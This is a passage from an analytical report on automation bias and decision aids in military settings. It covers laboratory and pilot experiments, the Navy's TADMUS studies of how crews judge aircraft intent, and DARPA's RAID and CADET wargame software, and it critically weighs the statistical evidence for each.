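To test the second part, they trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half and gave them printed decision sheets. One version showed only the data on each missile, and the other added the computer's suggested solutions. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that more automation doesn't necessarily improve performance and that suggestions could cause automation bias, so they automated the final choice as little as possible. Printed sheets differ greatly from a console, but they isolate the effect of adding a suggestion.

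*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which pilots dealt with a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist told them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. A quarter of the pilots would therefore probably have made the mistake anyway, and the automated checklist accounts for the other 50 percentage points.

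Several differences could explain why the pilots' rate was so much higher than the 8% and 18% in the aircraft task. The pilots received a specific instruction to act, in an emergency, from equipment they normally had reason to trust. The cadets and civilians had already committed themselves to an answer before they saw any advice. The tasks differ in too many other ways to say which of these mattered most.

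### Degrees of automation

Researchers have also pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the software did more within one function, such as choosing an action, or also took over a later function. The pooled measure is a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance improved with every step up in automation, −1 if it got worse with every step, and 0 if there was no overall trend.

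| Performance | All experiments that measured it | Where the software went from analysing to choosing |
|---|---|---|
| While the automation worked | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| After it broke down and the person took over | −0.34 | −0.90 |

The first column is what Bainbridge would have predicted. People with more automation did better while it worked and worse after it stopped. The second column suggests that the danger is greatest when people stop choosing actions for themselves. Someone who still has to choose must keep up with the situation and is therefore better prepared to take over.

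That mechanism is plausible, but the correlation of −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Six experiments included the step from analysing to choosing, and only two of them appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. Both came from the same research group and had correlations of about −0.82 and −1. Rank correlations also show only the direction of an effect, so a −1 could mean that people took two seconds longer to respond or that they lost control of the process.

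Operators usually notice when software stops working, but a wrong recommendation looks like any other. In one pair of experiments on supervising an automated process, operators had trouble taking over only with the most automated aid, but they showed automation bias with every aid. Removing recommendations from a display may therefore not be enough to prevent that bias. For example, a Patriot crew that chose its own response to the Tornado would still have started from the software's wrong label.

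Automation bias may also depend on whether software needs the operator's consent to act or acts unless vetoed. In a simulation of one person supervising several drones, operators whose software acted unless they vetoed it showed signs of this bias. With a veto system, the software goes ahead both when operators wrongly trust it and when they aren't paying attention.

Most participants in the pooled experiments were students, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts. But faulty aids also impair professionals. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers noticed aircraft on conflicting courses sooner and more reliably with a dependable alerting aid than without one. When the aid was imperfect, their performance fell significantly. It tended to be worse when the aid missed conflicts than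 when it raised false alarms, although this difference was marginal. Jovchevski and colleagues cite similar evidence from medicine, where wrong computer advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. They also cite a later study in which experienced pilots were more likely to miss a problem that the automation had failed to announce.

### What time pressure does

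In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, harder rounds made participants about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice. The harder rounds combined less time with a more obscured picture, so the survey doesn't show whether time pressure alone makes people rely more on an aid. Switching more often is also reasonable when the picture is worse, because people have less reason to trust their own answers.

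Time pressure also complicates the definition of automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person doesn't look at readily available evidence against the automation, from strong automation bias, in which the person sees that evidence and follows the automation anyway. They argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload are not automation bias. By that standard, a sailor with 1.5 seconds per target who approves a bad shot may not be biased. The fault would lie with whoever assigned the task, and training the sailor to be more sceptical would not fix it.

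The two kinds also need different remedies. Putting the conflicting evidence in the middle of the screen could help someone who hasn't looked at it, but would do little for someone who has looked and trusts the software more.

### Which remedies work, and what they cost in time

*Showing evidence without a recommendation* has the most support, from the Tomahawk study and, less firmly, from the pooled experiments. Its drawback is that people generally performed better with more automation, as long as the automation worked. It also leaves the choice to the person, which may be impossible with 128 missiles or eight incoming targets. Cummings and Guerlain propose a compromise in which software narrows the options and a person picks from them. This saves time where rules are enough and keeps the person involved where rules fall short.

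Stating confidence changes what people do but does not necessarily make them more accurate. Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. Civilians in the comparison group switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was sensible, but the label was uninformative because the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other one in this experiment. The cadets would respond in the same way to a real aid with a misleading test record.

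A confidence figure for each recommendation would probably be more useful than a general description of the software. In the drone simulation, operators tended to treat all probabilities alike when the display didn't show uncertainty. A trustworthy figure could also free time for the uncertain targets. Suppose eight targets share a 77-second window, and the aid gives near-certain figures for six of them. If the crew spends 5 seconds on each of those six, it has 47 seconds left for the other two, or more than 23 seconds each. Dividing the time equally would leave less than 10 seconds for each target.

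Having people decide before they see the advice is a popular idea. In both aircraft experiments, everyone who received advice had already answered, so there was no comparison group to show whether deciding first helped. It might even make people cling to a wrong answer, particularly as the screen reminded them what they had said. Deciding first also takes time. If the first judgement takes 7 to 10 seconds, a crew with a 12-second window has 2 to 5 seconds left to consider the aid's answer. A crew with eight targets in the longer window has just under 10 seconds for each, which leaves less than 3 seconds or none.

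*Failure training* lets people see the aid fail before they have to depend on it. None of the 18 pooled experiments used it, although other research has found that it affects how people perform with automation. It has the great advantage of taking no time during the encounter. It would also be fairly easy to test at West Point, by giving half of a class practice with an aid that fails and comparing the two halves later. That test would provide much more evidence about training than comparing cadets with civilians does.

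Jovchevski and colleagues propose building friction into the aid, so that the operator has to stop and reflect before accepting its output. They haven't tested this. The idea suits a planning staff with time to spare better than a ship's crew, because it works by slowing people down.

Sometimes the best remedy is to keep the person from intervening. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the correct angle, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn uses the case to argue that putting a human in the loop doesn't by itself make a system safe. The case is favourable to automation because the computer controls its own aircraft in a manoeuvre that engineers understand very well.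 The task also involves no deception by an adversary and doesn't require inferring anyone's intent.

### What the laboratory leaves out

The aids in these experiments are wrong too often to represent real ones. A navy would be unlikely to install an adviser that is wrong half the time on a warship. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Participants in the aircraft task got no feedback after practice, so they could not come to trust the aid by seeing it proved right. The 8% and 18% figures may therefore be too low for a crew whose aid has been right for months.

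Experimenters use so many errors because studying rare ones takes too many trials. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, collecting 100 responses to wrong advice takes 100,000 trials, or 10,000 people doing ten trials each. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, used a design that needs fewer trials. They let people work with an aid that functioned correctly many times and then studied the first failure, which was either wrong advice or missing advice. This is closer to what a crew faces, but each person provides only one response to a first failure.

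The other large gap is the lack of evidence on what happens when an aid fails to give advice. The aircraft experiments couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants who received no recommendation had no opportunity to change their answer. In air defence, a threat that the software never flags may be the most dangerous case. The result from the air traffic controllers is marginal evidence that missed alerts do more harm than false ones, but unfortunately the larger studies left out missed alerts.

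The cadets also earned the same tiny amount of course credit for finishing the survey whether or not their answers were right. Calling a friendly aircraft an enemy counted the same as calling an enemy friendly, so the results don't show how people would weigh the risk of shooting a friendly aircraft against the risk of missing a threat. A person might check more carefully for fear of killing a friendly pilot, or fire sooner for fear of being killed. The median time for the whole survey was 12 minutes, which is too short for fatigue or boredom to matter much.

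Finally, each participant worked alone, whereas a tactical action officer hears from colleagues who may be repeating one another and follows procedures that someone else wrote. In their earlier report on Patriot and Aegis, Kahn and colleagues concluded that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Standing orders can also contribute. If the procedure requires a crew to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants, a member who obeys will make the same errors that these experiments count as bias, and testing individuals one at a time won't reveal the cause.

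## Experiments on how naval crews judge intent

After USS Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). It studied how stress affects the way ships' crews judge unknown aircraft, and how better training or displays could help. Riffenburgh (1991), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study*, describes it as a joint project of two Navy laboratories, in San Diego and Orlando. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, trace it to the attack on Stark as well as the Vincennes shootdown.

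The researchers had experienced naval officers run peacekeeping missions near a coast in a San Diego simulator of a ship's combat information center. The missions presented many tracks in a short time, some of them deliberately ambiguous. Even experienced teams using the Navy's existing displays sometimes lost their grasp of the situation. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) lists the typical errors. Officers mixed up similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033. They misremembered climbing aircraft as descending, or attributed one aircraft's actions to another. Some kept their first assessment of a track whatever they learned later.

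Most of these errors also appear in the Vincennes investigation, either as findings or as possibilities. Ordinary crews made the same kinds of mistake in these experiments, which partly answers the objection that investigators study only failures. But the researchers knew the Vincennes case well and were looking for errors like these, and a list of errors doesn't show how common each one is.

### Recognising a pattern or building a story

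Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, interviewed 31 experienced members of Aegis crews and reconstructed 14 real incidents containing 183 decisions, of which 103 were judgements about what was going on. The crews made all 103 either by feature matching, which means recognising a pattern from earlier experience, or by story building, which means working out an explanation for evidence that doesn't fit a familiar pattern. Morrison and colleagues, drawing on the same research, put the shares at 87% for feature matching and 12% for story building.

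The crews compared options in only 5% of their decisions about what to do. If the other 80 decisions were all of this kind, they compared options about four times in 14 incidents.

Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, explains how people can decide well without comparing options. His model came from interviews with fire commanders, who made more than 80% of their decisions in under a minute. A commander sized up the fire, thought of the usual response and imagined carrying it out. If it worked in imagination, the commander went ahead, and otherwise repaired the plan or moved on to the next most typical response.

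This suggests that an aid with only seconds to help should not start by ranking courses of action. Once officers have decided that a track is an attacking fighter, the rules of engagement and their training largely determine the response. A mistake about intent then leads almost directly to a shot, without a later comparison of options that might reveal the mistake.

The interviews can't show how often recognition gives the right answer. People recalled the incidents afterwards, and the Vincennes crew's memories of the airliner's height show how unreliable such recall can be. Klein also says this kind of research studies tasks with no right answer, and so treats the experts' own strategies as the standard. An officer's identification of an aircraft as an F-14 would count as feature matching whether it was right or wrong.

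The experimenters who asked cadets and civilians to identify pictures of aircraft knew the right answers, so they could count errors. Klein therefore goes too far in saying that artificial tasks with inexperienced people don't produce useful findings. A simulator could in principle combine known answers with experienced crews, since whoever writes the scenario decides each aircraft's intent.

### The cues officers check first

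Later in the programme, researchers asked exactly what officers look at. The participants in the studies that Liebhaber and Feher summarise had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence jobs on Aegis ships. They drew on 18 cues altogether, but usually only 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. The researchers weighted each cue by how often officers used it and how early. Six stood out, in this order:

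1. Origin, meaning the country the aircraft probably came from
2. Its IFF reply
3. Intelligence reports
4. Height
5. Distance from a known air route
6. Radar emissions, which can reveal the type of radar on board

Speed, course and distance from the ship ranked lower, even though they determine how soon an aircraft could attack. They are weaker evidence of whose aircraft it is.

For Flight 655, the top three cues (the shared airfield, the stray IFF reply and the intelligence warning) all suggested a threat. Height and air route suggested the opposite, but an officer who weighted the cues in the usual order might have remained worried even with the correct height. This gives some support to Admiral Crowe's doubt that checking the height would have saved the airliner.

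Officers also used different but overlapping sets of cues for suspected airliners and suspected military aircraft. Liebhaber and Feher call each set, together with the values an officer expects to see, a template. Officers gave lower threat ratings to aircraft that matched the relevant template, so unexpected values counted as a sign of danger.

Officers did not appear to change templates when the data conflicted with the one they were using. In about 36% of cases with unexpected data, they attributed the data to some other cause or guessed what the pilot intended. For example, an officer might suppose that a low-flying airliner had just taken off. Such explanations are often right, which makes the habit hard to correct. But an officer who can explain each oddity separately may never ask whether the aircraft is something else.

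### One ambiguous track

Liebhaber and Feher turned these findings into a model that gives each track a threat rating from 1 to 7. It starts with the baseline rating in the template and checks the six main cues. Each observation moves the rating up or down. The model also records how well the track fits the template. An unexpected observation lowers the fit by the cue's weight, and a later expected one adds it back. If all six cues are as expected, the model stops. Otherwise it continues through the lesser cues until the fit returns to 100% or no cues remain.

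Suppose the officer thinks an unknown track is an airliner. In the table, only the 0.2 points for a speed of 250 knots come from the paper, and the other values are invented.

| Cue | Observation | Expected of an airliner? | Rating so far | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | 2.0 | 100% |
| Origin | Hostile country, shared airfield | Yes | 2.6 | 100% |
| IFF | Mode III reply | Yes | 2.1 | 100% |
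| Intelligence | Nothing relevant | Yes | 2.1 | 100% |
| Height | 10,000 ft | No | 2.9 | 84% |
| Air route | 5 miles outside it | No | 3.6 | 70% |
| Radar emissions | Weather radar only | Yes | 3.2 | 82% |
| Speed | 250 knots | Yes | 3.4 | 91% |
| Course | Parallel to the route, closing | Yes | 3.8 | 100% |

The model stops at 3.8, around the middle of the scale, without using the aircraft's distance. The aircraft's ordinary speed and course have restored the fit that was lost because it was low and off its route, but nothing has explained those two surprises.

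Changing one observation can shift the score substantially. In the paper's example, a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8 points instead of 0.2, which would put this track at 5.0 after the speed check rather than 3.4. Changing the starting assumption can shift it even more. If the officer had begun with a fighter template and a baseline of 4.5, the same changes for the first six cues would have produced 5.7 instead of 3.2.

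The points represent officers' opinions of how threatening each observation is, so a rating of 3.8 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of attack. Adding them looks a bit like Bayesian updating, in which adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios has the same effect as multiplying the ratios. Smith and Marshall, writing about decision aids for air defence, note that crews have incomplete knowledge of the relevant prior probabilities. A template's baseline in effect replaces those probabilities with a habitual starting assumption.

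Liebhaber and Feher argue that officers weren't simply adding up evidence, because checking more cues did not produce higher ratings. That doesn't follow, since some cues lower the rating, so their sum can rise or fall as more are added, as it does in the table.

### How well the model matched the officers

The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.708 with those of 17 experienced officers, where 1 would be perfect agreement in the pattern of ratings. A correlation of that size across ten tracks would give about the reported p-value of .022. If there were ten, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.14 to 0.93. The model's ratings probably resemble the officers' to some degree, but it is very unclear from this test how closely.

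It also rated enemy tracks higher than friendly ones, as officers had in earlier studies. That is reassuring, but it is a hard test only if the enemy aircraft were trying to look friendly.

Liebhaber and Feher add that the model stayed within the range of the experts' own variation, but they give no figure for that range. The omission matters because, if one officer rates a track 2 and another rates it 6, a model can fall anywhere between them and still count as performing like an expert. Disagreement that wide would also be a finding itself, because the same aircraft might be safe from one ship and in danger from another.

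### Testing a display of the evidence

Years before that model, the San Diego researchers had built a prototype display. They designed it to leave as much of the decision as possible to the captain and the tactical action officer. One panel plotted the track's height against its distance from the ship and showed its past movements and the reach of each side's weapons. An arrow showed whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, which crews otherwise had to work out for themselves. Another panel showed which planned responses were due and which the crew had already carried out.

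Another panel, Basis for Assessment, listed the evidence for and against the current view of the track and the assumptions behind that view. For instance, the crew might have to assume that an aircraft was carrying a weapon to call it a threat. Seeing that assumption written down might prompt them to send a friendly aircraft to look.

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version with eight expert teams. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, and the order varied between teams. At set moments, the researchers asked the teams which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Other experts judged whether the teams took the actions the rules of engagement required.

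| Measure | Effect of adding the prototype |
|---|---|
| Naming critical tracks, early and midway | Significantly better |
| Naming critical tracks, late | About the same |
| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | Significantly more often |
| Warning threat tracks or aiming fire-control radar at them | No difference |
| Voice messages passing on sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Share of conversation about the critical tracks | No significant difference |

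Earlier recognition gives crews more time to decide without any change to the missile or the radar. Late in the scenario, the critical tracks were probably obvious to everyone. The teams also rated the display 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness and 4.16 out of 5 for ease of use.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. The test reported for the voice messages implies 16 paired comparisons, but there were only eight teams, and two results from the same team aren't independent. The test statistic was 2.16, just above the 2.13 needed for significance with 16 pairs but below the 2.36 needed with eight. Averaging each team's results first would also change the statistic, so the result might still be significant, but it is borderline.

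The lack of change in warnings is also a problem. Morrison and colleagues had predicted that better-informed teams would take provocative actions later. Several of the experts suggested afterwards that warnings might be a poor measure, since a captain who understands the situation may reasonably hold back. They may be right, but if so, more warnings, fewer warnings or no change could each be taken as a sign of a good display.

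The test has larger gaps as evidence about inferring intent. The researchers couldn't measure what each panel contributed, so they couldn't tell whether the list of evidence for and against helped. Officers looked most at the panels showing the track's data, its movements and the planned responses. They said the evidence list helped substantially when the data were ambiguous and they had time to read it, so it may help less when a crew has only 12 seconds.

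The results also lack a count of wrongful attacks. Morrison and colleagues say the evidence list makes a crew less likely to engage friendly or neutral aircraft by mistake, but they base this on the list's design and the officers' ratings. Crews that defend more quickly against real threats could also act more quickly against aircraft that only look threatening. Because the programme began after an airliner was shot down, it should have reported wrongful attacks alongside defensive actions against real threats.

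### Copying the experts

The officers had complained that the prototype's way of ranking threats was too simple, so researchers went on to study cues in detail. Liebhaber and Feher then wrote that a better system should, among other things, produce a priority list that closely matches people's own, and protect people from biases such as looking only for evidence that supports a first impression.

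These aims conflict. If officers cling to their first template, software that closely matches their rankings will reproduce any errors that result. It may also make those errors more persuasive, because an officer who sees the same ranking on the screen may mistake it for independent support. The crew of Vincennes may have made a similar mistake when the report that the aircraft was descending was repeated.

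A model's agreement with experts is also weak evidence that it is correct. If officers' ratings had a correlation of 0.6 with pilots' real intent, a model with a correlation of 0.708 with those ratings could have a correlation with real intent of anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.99. The range is this wide because the model might have reproduced the accurate part of the officers' judgement or mainly their errors.

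Copying does have some advantages, though, because software applies the same weights every time and doesn't confuse 7003 with 7033. On Vincennes, a model reading the Aegis data would have received the correct altitude throughout. It would still have received the aircraft's origin and the intelligence warning, and also the false IFF reply if the separate console had supplied it. The main benefit would have been accurate memory and arithmetic, and the model would have provided no better understanding of the pilot.

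Fitting a model to true intentions instead would require many approaches with known outcomes, including a fair number of attacks. Real attacks are too rare for that. Scenario writers can invent as many attacks as researchers want, but the model would then learn how the writers think attackers behave.

The proposed successor to the evidence panel has the more modest aim of presenting information better. It would show the raw value of each cue, with bars for how much that cue raises or lowers the threat rating. It would also keep a history of the ratings and of any changes in the track's number, which might have helped on Vincennes. Officers wanted the overall threat described as high, medium or low because a number seemed falsely precise. That is fair for a rating built from opinions, but a captain can't tell from three labels whether the chance of an attack is high enough to justify firing,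 and needs to know that before turning the key.

Liebhaber and Feher had not yet tested this display with users when they described it. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned experiments combining the earlier display with training. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced shipboard trainer that grew out of the programme. Public replications of the display test are hard to find.

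The cue model has lasted longer as part of other researchers' simulations. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* draws on the model and cites it as showing that users "definitely" created templates. Liebhaber and Feher were more cautious. They inferred the templates from officers' answers, did not study how officers form them, and called for more research to confirm the findings.

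## Wargames in which software predicted live opponents

In the Navy's simulator, whoever wrote the scenario decided what each pilot intended. Software in the Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) programme faced a harder test because experienced wargamers played the enemy and could change their plans at any time. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, ran RAID from 2004 to 2008. DARPA wanted software that could estimate an enemy's goals, deceptions, movements and positions during a battle in a city, fast enough for a commander to use.

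### How RAID made its predictions

Ownby and Kott (2006), in *Reading the Mind of the Enemy*, describe the software and its first two experiments. One part used a Bayesian belief network, a set of linked probabilities, to estimate the likely emotions, desires and goals of Red, the enemy team, from its actions. It then narrowed the possibilities by comparing the team's current behaviour with its past behaviour, and ran simulated copies of the team forward to predict what it might do next.

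A game search predicted movements by using a few general rules to discard most possible moves, then examining the rest. Because it looked for good moves for both Red and Blue, the friendly side, it also produced advice for Blue.

A deception module looked for feints, decoys and hidden forces. Among other things, it compared what Red would give up to carry out a deception with what Red would gain if Blue believed it. The commander saw the results as alerts and as an animated map of where each side's teams would go and where they would probably fight.

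In 2005 RAID forecast up to 30 minutes ahead. Each forecast took 120 seconds on average and 300 at most.

### Two-hour battles

Each game took place in a simulated square kilometre of city. Blue had 18 teams of four soldiers and five armoured vehicles, and Red had 20 teams of three fighters. Blue's mission might be to defend buildings, rescue an aircrew or withdraw to a meeting point. Five people trained in insurgent tactics played Red. When Blue had four buildings to protect, Red sometimes attacked all four and sometimes only one or two.

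The same Blue commander played each scenario twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of two operations experts and two intelligence experts. The order varied. Interviews afterwards confirmed that the Red players couldn't tell whether the commander was using RAID or the staff.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Battle score, both experiments | Higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs |
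| Average battle score, second experiment (nine pairs) | 75.5 with RAID, 72.3 with the staff |
| Error in predicting where Red teams would be | About twice as large for the staff |
| Feints detected, out of nine | Four by RAID, three by the staff |
| Spotting demoralised Red teams, second experiment | RAID was 10 to 15 minutes faster |

### Was RAID better than the staff?

A fair coin comes up heads 11 or more times in 18 tosses about 24% of the time, so the number of wins is weak evidence that RAID was better. The scores aren't much stronger evidence. Ownby and Kott give a standard deviation of 10 points and a statistical significance of 81%, which are consistent if the 10 points is the standard deviation of the differences between paired games. If so, chance alone would give RAID a lead of at least 3.2 points about 19% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs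 from about −4.5 to +10.9. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.2 points, DARPA would have needed nearly 80 pairs of games.

Ownby and Kott claim statistically significant evidence that RAID's predictions were as accurate and effective as the staff's. The battle scores support "as effective" better than "more effective". DARPA wanted RAID to match a staff, and the interval makes it unlikely that RAID scored more than about five points worse.

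But matching the staff is only impressive if the staff helped the commander. The experiments had no games in which the commander worked alone, and Ownby and Kott point out that commanders at this level don't normally have a staff during a battle. The researchers also excluded a few pairs because something had contaminated the comparison. They may well have been right to do so, but if three of those pairs were wins for the staff, including them would change the software's result from 11 out of 18 to 11 out of 21.

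The battle score also combined the effects of RAID's predictions and its planning. Commanders had to follow RAID's general recommendations, deviating only as needed to carry them out. They said afterwards that RAID's detailed advice about their own forces had helped them see the importance of timing. Good advice like this could raise the score even if the predictions about Red were mediocre. The score was also a weighted sum of progress, Red deaths, Blue losses and collateral casualties, so the average could rise even if more civilians died.

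The games required commanders to follow the software's advice, which was a reasonable way to measure the software but did not test oversight. A commander who thought the advice was wrong could not simply reject it, so the games produced no data on how often people catch bad advice or veto good advice. The organisers also paused the battle every 15 minutes to give the commander new predictions, which removed much of the time pressure. On average, RAID took longer to produce a forecast than the 77-second window in the earlier missile example. DARPA could have tested oversight by letting commanders refuse advice and by planting some bad recommendations among the good ones.

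### Movements, feints and a cowardly team

RAID did best at predicting movement. In some games it predicted the locations of 19 of the 20 Red teams to within one building, meaning a team might go round one side of a building when RAID had predicted the other. Both RAID and the staff improved as the battle went on and the teams' destinations became clearer.

RAID's task was easier than judging an unknown aircraft. In 2005 both sides had complete and accurate information about every unit's location, strength and movement. Every team RAID had to predict was an enemy, so it never had to work out whether anyone was hostile. Buildings limited the routes that people on foot could take, and the mission gave Red fairly few places worth attacking.

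The feints are the most revealing part of the trial because everyone could see every unit, so a feint could only work by misleading people about its purpose. RAID missed five of the nine feints and the staff missed six, a difference that Ownby and Kott acknowledge isn't significant. With so few feints, RAID's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%.

They also don't report how many genuine movements RAID wrongly flagged as feints, and the detection rate means little without that number. Suppose Red made 100 genuine movements as well as the nine feints. If RAID flagged 10% of the genuine ones, only four of its 14 alerts would be right, and a commander might reasonably start to ignore its alerts.

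The results on emotions need even more caution. The organisers told certain Red teams to act out emotions and to log the actions they took to show them. RAID generally identified the same teams as the staff did, but sooner. In one game it labelled a team on Blue's flank "cowardly". The commander decided not to reinforce the flank and kept advancing, and the team never attacked.

The prediction was right, but the wargamers had been asked to act afraid, and fighters who are actually frightened may behave differently. A real enemy could also hang back deliberately to persuade the commander to leave that flank weak. RAID would then have to recognise this as a feint, and it caught fewer than half of the feints in these games.

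### When most of the enemy was hidden

In later experiments, the organisers concealed most of Red's forces, so Blue typically started with information on only 20% to 25% of them. Reports during the battle could also be incomplete or wrong. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) compared how well RAID and a human staff could locate Red's teams under these conditions.

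To score an estimate, the evaluators drew a circle around each estimated position and enlarged all the circles together until half of Red's actual positions lay inside them. A smaller radius meant a better estimate. The radius was 76 m or less for 60% of RAID's estimates and 115 m or less for 60% of the staff's. It was within 50 m for about 34% of RAID's estimates and 10% of the staff's.

RAID's lead is clearer here than in the battle scores, but a circle with a 76 m radius covers about 1.8 hectares, which in a dense city can include many buildings. An estimate this imprecise could help a commander choose a route, but it couldn't justify firing at a particular house.

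The measure also leaves out the half of Red's teams that were hardest to find. With 20 Red teams, only ten had to be inside the circles, and Blue might have known where four or five of them started. Kott and Milks acknowledge that requiring the circles to contain 60% of the positions instead of 50% could significantly change the conclusions.

The 76 m figure is also hard to judge because the published results don't include a comparison with blind guessing. If someone with no information placed 20 guesses in an even grid over a square kilometre, and Red's teams were spread evenly across it, circles with a radius of 89 m around the guesses would contain about half of the teams. That is better than the staff's 115 m and not far behind RAID's 76 m. Over the full 2 km by 2 km map, the same grid would need a radius of 178 m, so both RAID and the staff would be much more accurate than blind guessing.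 This is only a rough comparison, because real teams bunch together.

Recording delays may also have lowered the staff's accuracy. RAID's estimates went into the log automatically for every minute of the game, while the staff produced new ones about every 15 minutes and had to enter them by hand. A fighter walking at 1.3 m/s covers the 39 m difference between the two figures in 30 seconds, so even a short delay could account for much of the gap when teams were moving.

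Kott and Milks compared RAID with people because its raw accuracy depends heavily on how well the enemy hides. This is sensible, but it shows only which did better, and a commander also needs to know whether either is good enough to act on. Their figures also cover only Red's current positions, so they are some evidence that RAID was better at finding a partly hidden force, but not that it got better at recognising feints.

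### Why the staff did worse

Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015), in *Kinetic and Cyber*, review RAID and a related DARPA programme. They say the human staffs often fixed on a pattern they had learned earlier and discounted evidence against it, much as the naval officers kept their first template for an aircraft. This led to gross errors against an inventive Red side. The software had no experience or intuition, but its errors were significantly smaller on average, which implies that the staffs had enough information to do better.

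Kott and colleagues also report that battle scores rose as estimates of the enemy became more accurate. This is often given as the reason for building such software, but winning could instead have improved the estimates, since a Blue force that is advancing may see more of the enemy. The researchers describe some of these estimates as covering the enemy's intent, but they measured accuracy as the distance between estimated and actual positions. This measures movement and would not distinguish a feint from a real attack along the same street.

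The staff's estimates tended to be worse when they discussed more. Kott and colleagues suggest that discussion used up attention. Confusing battles might also have caused both the extra discussion and the poor estimates.

The related programme, Multicell and Dismounted Command and Control, ran from 2004 to 2007. In its simulated battles, soldiers in mock-up vehicles had plentiful data from drones and ground sensors, and fought a live Red force. Commanders interpreted the available information correctly only about 60% of the time, and tended to overestimate how complete their picture was. In one experiment, the researchers examined seven episodes in which commanders consulted others. Three improved the commander's understanding, two distracted the commander from something more important, and two reinforced a mistake. Seven episodes are too few to establish a rate, but they show that consulting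 a colleague does not always help.

In the same experiments, commanders often assumed that their subordinates understood their intent because everyone could see the same screen, but the subordinates could not work it out from the picture. The subordinates were on the same side as the commanders, who had no wish to deceive them, so an enemy's intent should be even harder to read from a map.

### Plans that only seemed to anticipate the enemy

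RAID was tested against an opponent, whereas CADET, an earlier program that filled in the details of US Army battle plans, was only judged by a panel. A human planner gave CADET between two and 20 main tasks, and in about 20 seconds it expanded them into as many as 500 detailed actions.

According to Kott and Ownby, the nine officers who graded the plans blind gave CADET's plans an average of 4.2 out of 10 and the human plans 4.4. The difference is negligible, given a standard deviation of about 2. A score of 5 meant typical of current practice, so the officers rated both sets slightly below that level on average.

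The saving in time was much larger. CADET's user spent about 0.4 person-hours on each plan, compared with 16 for a human staff. Nobody appears to have timed the staff, though. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) says that experienced observers estimated four or five officers working for three to four hours, or 12 to 20 person-hours. CADET would still be 30 to 50 times faster. A retired officer spent most of the 0.4 hours reviewing and lightly editing the output, so the judges graded the combined work of a person and a program.

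CADET's plans looked far-sighted partly because each stored enemy reaction triggered a Blue response. It also planned backwards from key events the human planner had chosen, so preparations for them appeared early in the plan. CADET could not reason about deception, but the judges never felt that its plans took too little account of the enemy.

If nine experienced officers couldn't tell that CADET had done no look-ahead, a commander approving one plan in a hurry probably won't either. CADET presented its plans in the usual format, a synchronization matrix, which is a large table showing which unit does what and when. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) says that this table is much less useful for presenting a computer's reasoning than for recording one's own. A list of the enemy moves the software had considered and rejected would be more useful to a reviewer,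 and for CADET that list would have been empty.

### What became of RAID

DARPA and the Army tested RAID in six experiments, according to UCD Engineering News' *Linguistic Geometry*, a favourable account of the company behind the game search. The battle scores Ownby and Kott published come from the first two experiments.

The Army then started to adapt the software. In November 2007, Stilman Advanced Strategies won a two-year contract to connect it to the Army's command network for brigades and smaller units, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Stilman to apply DARPA RAID technology to Army FBCB2 battle-management program* (2007). Kott and Milks describe tests with real soldiers and vehicles at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, where a company commander used RAID while riding in a command vehicle. The software continually updated its estimates of likely ambushes, concealed positions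 and escape routes, but Kott and Milks don't report how accurate these were. The Army also planned to test RAID within its main intelligence system.

Inknowvation's *RAID Technology Innovative Research, Predictive and Causal Modeling for NAVSEA* lists a Navy contract from 2017 to 2020 to use a later version of RAID for planning ships' missions and matching weapons to targets. In its own description, the company promises better awareness when information is limited. RAID's results against 60 fighters on foot are weak evidence for that, because ships and missiles move differently and leave much less time for a two-minute forecast.

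These contracts show that the armed forces thought the software worth developing further. They don't show that it worked in the field.

### COMPASS and slower conflicts

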